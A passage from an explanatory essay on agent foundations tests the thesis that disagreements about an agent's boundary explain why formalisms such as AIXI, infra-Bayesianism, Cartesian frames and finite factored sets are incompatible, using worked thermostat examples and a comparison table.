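| Always cools | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The cautious policy gets less reward when odd days are harmless, but its reward never falls below 0.70. A Bayesian agent with more hypotheses would soon learn that the unit always cools on odd days, because that pattern is simple. It might never learn patterns more complicated than all of its hypotheses, but the cautious policy would still get at least 0.70 under those patterns.

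Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn, because it gives prior weights to many such sets and finds out which describe the world. Updating is more complicated than in the Bayesian case, because an agent that updates every distribution in a set separately may later abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced plain sets with more general objects.

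The first prediction is partly right about this pair. Any of AIXI's hypotheses can be rewritten as an infra-Bayesian one, a set with a single member. But the two theories are meant to provide different kinds of guarantee. AIXI does best on average over its hypotheses, whereas Kosoy wants an agent that eventually does well whichever hypothesis is true. Irreversible mistakes are one obstacle to that second guarantee. If one of two switches permanently ruins the room and the agent can't tell which, no policy is safe in both possible worlds. Another obstacle is passwords. If the room warms only after the controller enters a particular code, the code may contain only 20 bits of information, yet finding it by trial and error would take about half a million attempts on average. Both obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed about where the agent ends.

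Kosoy's view also implies that many failures of independence follow from a more general problem about uncertainty. On AXRP, Kosoy described an agent's inability to model itself as a case of nonrealizability, because an agent is too big to fit among its own hypotheses. Kosoy said the same about Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. An agent can't fully predict something that is predicting it, so the predictor isn't among the agent's hypotheses either. This may not account for the whole boundary question, since a better treatment of uncertainty doesn't determine whether the sensor is part of the agent, but it directly challenges a thesis that treats the boundary as the more basic problem.

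### Friston and Critch

Friston's four kinds of state translate directly into Critch's. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch reports finding a diagram nearly identical to his own in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston.

Critch built a separate theory anyway, partly because of disagreement with free-energy minimisation and partly because Friston's writings seemed "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. Critch found the 2022 book, which aims to explain Friston's ideas more clearly, only after finishing a second draft. This suggests that poor communication kept the theories separate as much as disagreement about agents did. In this case, a shared attitude to the boundary made it easy to translate between the theories but gave neither side a reason to adopt the other's.

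Natural latents and condensation fit the first prediction better, since the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. But the researchers also know each other's work well and all use information theory, so the boundary can't fully explain why their results connect.

### Translations that should have been difficult

The second prediction fails on a simple example. AIXI assumes its boundary and Cartesian frames treat it as a choice, yet AIXI's two-step problem with the unknown unit can easily be written as a frame. Each row is a complete policy, each column is one of the two programs, and each cell is the history they produce together. If the policy starts with "on", the two programs give different percepts, so there are four ways to respond. If it starts with "off", both programs give the same percept, so there are two. The frame therefore has six distinct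 rows and two columns.

The translation omits the programs' weights and the rewards, so the frame shows what each policy can bring about but not that starting with "on" is the better bet. The translation works even though the two theories disagree about whether the boundary is fixed. The weights and rewards it omits represent probabilities and preferences, which are not part of the boundary.

Critch's model is a harder case, because Critch wants a definition that fits boundaries in the world, whereas Garrabrant lets the modeller pick them. Critch still compares the model to a Cartesian frame extended over time, and the heated room shows how far the comparison holds. In a table for the room, each row can be a deterministic decision rule that gives the next stored value and switch position from the current stored value, switch position and reading. Each column can be a deterministic rule that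 gives the next temperature and reading from the current temperature, reading and switch position. If the starting state is fixed, a row and a column together determine everything that happens afterwards, so the table is a Cartesian frame whose worlds are complete histories.

This works only if the boundary is perfect. In the leaky controller, the room's heat sometimes sets the stored value directly, so the same stored value, switch position and reading can lead to different results in a warm room and a cold one. No row then describes the controller. A frame also can't express the leak's size, 0.034 bits. That omission again comes from how frames treat probability, but the inability to represent the leak at all is a failure at the interface, as the thesis would predict.

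Some translations work in only one direction. Every division into objects translates into a frame, but the factorisation based on whether the switch suits the room doesn't translate back. This is a disagreement about where to place the boundary, so it supports the thesis. Stuart Armstrong has also mapped Cartesian frames to generalised models, which describe possible worlds by their features. That mapping is weaker evidence either way, because generalised models are a general language for describing the world and include no rival account of where agents end.

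The mathematics of Cartesian frames isn't specific to agents, so someone could use all its theorems without holding any view about agency. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Cartesian frames are the same objects as Chu spaces, which mathematicians already used to generalise matrices, partial orders and various algebraic structures.

### Finite factored sets

Some of the toolkits don't posit an agent. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of possible states and the ways of factoring it. A factorisation is a collection of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one state. Four states have four factorisations, which are the three pairs of yes-or-no questions described earlier and the single question "which state is it?" Twelve states have 13,638,241 factorisations.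 A set with a prime number of states has only the single-question factorisation.

The questions in a factorisation are its factors, and we can think of them as independent sources of randomness. Every other variable depends on some of these factors. Garrabrant calls the smallest set of factors that determines a variable its "history", but we will call them its "sources" to avoid confusion with AIXI's histories. Two variables that share no sources are independent whatever probabilities the factors have. One variable comes before another if its sources are some but not all of the other's. The theory therefore defines time in terms of factors, whereas AIXI's formalism and Critch's both begin with a sequence of steps.

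We can sometimes infer this order from data. Suppose a room is cold 70% of the time, and a thermostat sets the switch correctly with probability 0.9 whether the room is warm or cold. As before, the switch "suits" the room if it is on in a cold room or off in a warm one.

| | Switch suits the room | Switch doesn't suit the room |
|---|---|---|
| Cold room | on, 0.63 | off, 0.07 |
| Warm room | off, 0.27 | on, 0.03 |

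The temperature is independent of whether the switch suits the room, so Garrabrant's method assumes that these two variables share no sources. The switch's position and whether it suits the room together determine the temperature, so all the temperature's sources must be among theirs. None of them can be sources of "suits the room", so they must all be sources of the switch's position. By the same reasoning, all the sources of "suits the room" are also sources of the switch's position. "Suits the room" has at least one source, because the switch doesn't always suit the room, and that source isn't a source of the temperature. The switch's position therefore has every source that the temperature has and at least one more, so the temperature comes first.

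That is the right answer, since the thermostat responds to the room. Of Garrabrant's two ways of factoring the switch and the room, these data favour the one that treats "is the room cold?" and "does the switch suit the room?" as basic and derives the switch's position from them. A boundary drawn around physical objects would have made the switch basic.

The method fails if the room is cold exactly half the time. The switch's position is then also independent of whether it suits the room, so "suits the room" would share no sources with the temperature or with the switch. But the temperature and the switch together determine it, so it would have no sources at all and could never vary. Exact coincidences like this are a known difficulty. Garrabrant told AXRP that both his framework and Pearl's assume they don't just happen, and suggested that adding symmetries to factored sets might help. It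 is also unclear whether any general procedure can decide which facts about time follow from a given set of independences.

### From a network to a frame

Garrabrant notes that a model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent and which the environment. The theory can still define what it means for one variable to observe another, or be a subagent of another, without first specifying which variables are agents. Garrabrant told AXRP that avoiding this specification was part of the aim, but also admitted to being more confused than before about how to define an agent.

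*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts and extends the theory and shows how to turn any Bayesian network into a factored model. Each variable gets one factor for each combination of values its parents can take. For example, a network with a single arrow from the day (cold or mild) to the heater (on or off) becomes a model with three factors: the day, what the heater does on a cold day, and what it does on a mild day.

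We can combine the two heater factors into one with four values: "on", "off", "on if cold" and "off if cold". If we then label this factor "agent" and the day "environment", we get the four-row frame from the heated room, where the thermostat could observe the day and control the heater. These two steps turn a network of the kind people use to look for Markov blankets into a Cartesian frame, and only the labelling step requires a decision about agency.

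The reverse translation often fails, for a reason unrelated to agents. Suppose several sensors measure a room and a controller stores a noisy copy of their average. Once we know the average, the individual readings add no information about the stored value, and neither does the average if we already know the readings, because we can calculate it from them. Yet the readings and the average together do carry information about the stored value. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues show that no causal graph can have exactly these independences, because the standard rule for deriving independences from a graph doesn't allow for variables that are exact functions of others. Their models can represent such variables, which should help with descriptions at several levels of detail. They hope the theory will also help people understand systems in terms of goals, but they don't develop this idea.

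This work gives some support to the single-cause thesis. Garrabrant moved on from frames partly because he doubted their assumption of independence, so a question about the boundary led directly to new mathematics. But he also wanted a better account of time and abstraction. The resulting theory applies just as well to a world without agents, and a theorist can do nearly all of the mathematics before saying anything about the boundary.

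### Different aims

Unlike the boundary, Wentworth's and MacDermott's explanation accounts for the form that theorems take. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* explains that someone who wants to build an agent needs to find one design with strong properties, even if most agents lack them. Someone who wants to describe existing agents needs to show that every system of some kind has a particular form, even if the shared properties are weak. Wentworth's example of a design result is logical induction, a method that uses finite resources and eventually reaches sensible beliefs about mathematical statements. It was a major advance for people designing agents, but it reveals little about bacteria or cats.

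The theorems in this literature seem to reflect a difference in aims. Kim and Lee present one agent that learns to act optimally, while Wentworth and Lorell prove something about every latent that another observer might use. The difference in aims doesn't explain the division between Friston and Critch, who both describe living systems. Nor does it explain why AIXI and infra-Bayesianism differ, since *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* places infra-Bayesianism in a normative branch that it describes as a search for an embedded version of AIXI.

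Researchers' aims could also explain how they treat the boundary. An engineer designing a robot decides where its inputs go, so it is natural to assume an interface, while a biologist studying a colony of cells has to find one. If aims do explain this, certain treatments of the boundary could accompany certain mathematical tools because both depend on the researcher's purpose.

To separate the two explanations, we need theories that combine an aim with the less usual attitude to the boundary. Biehl and Virgo want to describe existing machines but assume a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Their tools are beliefs, rewards and optimal actions, much closer to AIXI's than to Critch's, so the mathematics seems to follow the attitude to the boundary. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism has the opposite combination. It is a theory of ideal agents that have to locate themselves in the physical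 world, and it keeps the sets of distributions from infra-Bayesianism, so its mathematics seems to follow the treatment of uncertainty. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they show that neither explanation works everywhere.

### Uncertainty, time and computation

A theory can represent uncertainty with one probability distribution, with a set of them, or without probabilities. This choice explains much of the difference between AIXI and infra-Bayesianism, and what was lost when AIXI's example was turned into a frame. It has little to do with the boundary, because a theory can use any of the three options whether it assumes a boundary or derives one.

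Disagreement about time explains why Demski and Garrabrant have worked with very different mathematics since writing *Embedded Agency* together. They share a diagnosis of what is wrong with placing an agent outside the world, so the boundary can hardly explain the difference. Garrabrant told AXRP that Demski was taking logical induction more seriously than anyone else. Garrabrant had helped to develop logical induction, but thought it was built on a notion of time that nobody yet understood.

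Limits on computation matter most for theories of ideal agents. They are the reason for logical induction and one of Kosoy's reasons for thinking that an agent's hypotheses will leave out the true environment. They explain much less about frames or Markov blankets, which are defined without reference to computation time.

### Working apart

Some of the incompatibility may be accidental. Garrabrant told AXRP that he had worked mostly alone for the previous year and found isolation useful, because trying to average his views with other people's had sometimes held him back. He also knew most of a category-theory version of finite factored sets, which might have made links to other formalisms easier to see. He left it out because he trusted his taste in category theory less and didn't want to make readers learn it first. Economists and decision theorists already used sets of distributions under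 the name "imprecise probability", but Kosoy told AXRP of having only vaguely heard of that work before coming up with the idea for infra-Bayesianism.

Separate disciplines have the same effect on a larger scale. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how artificial intelligence, cybernetics, cognitive science, economics and biology model agents. Hallgren treats features such as memory as compressed descriptions that a field adopts because they predict well in its typical cases. On this view, fields can model agents differently without disagreeing about any particular system.

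This explanation works best where two theories have nearly the same content in different notation, as with Friston's and Critch's four kinds of state, but badly where the same person changes tools, as Garrabrant did.

The table sets out what seems to be the best explanation for six of the differences.

| Theories | Do they share an attitude to the boundary? | Main difference | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
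| AIXI and infra-Bayesianism | mostly | one distribution or a set of them | uncertainty, limits on computation |
| Friston and Critch | mostly | free energy, terminology | separate communities |
| Logical induction and factored sets | mostly | whether time is given or defined | time |
| AIXI and natural latents | no | results about one agent or about all observers | aims |
| Frames and factored sets | no | whether agent and environment vary separately by assumption | the boundary, time |
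| AIXI and infra-Bayesian physicalism | no | hypotheses about percepts or about physics | the boundary, uncertainty |

The boundary is a leading explanation for only two of these six pairs, and it isn't the only one in either case. Other pairs might give a different count, but the strong form of the thesis, that the boundary causes most of the incompatibility, seems to be wrong. MacDermott's experience also suggests this. *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* (2023) was meant to be a full review that sorted the field's work into enlightening categories, but MacDermott found this "pretty hard to do" and published the summaries without the categories.
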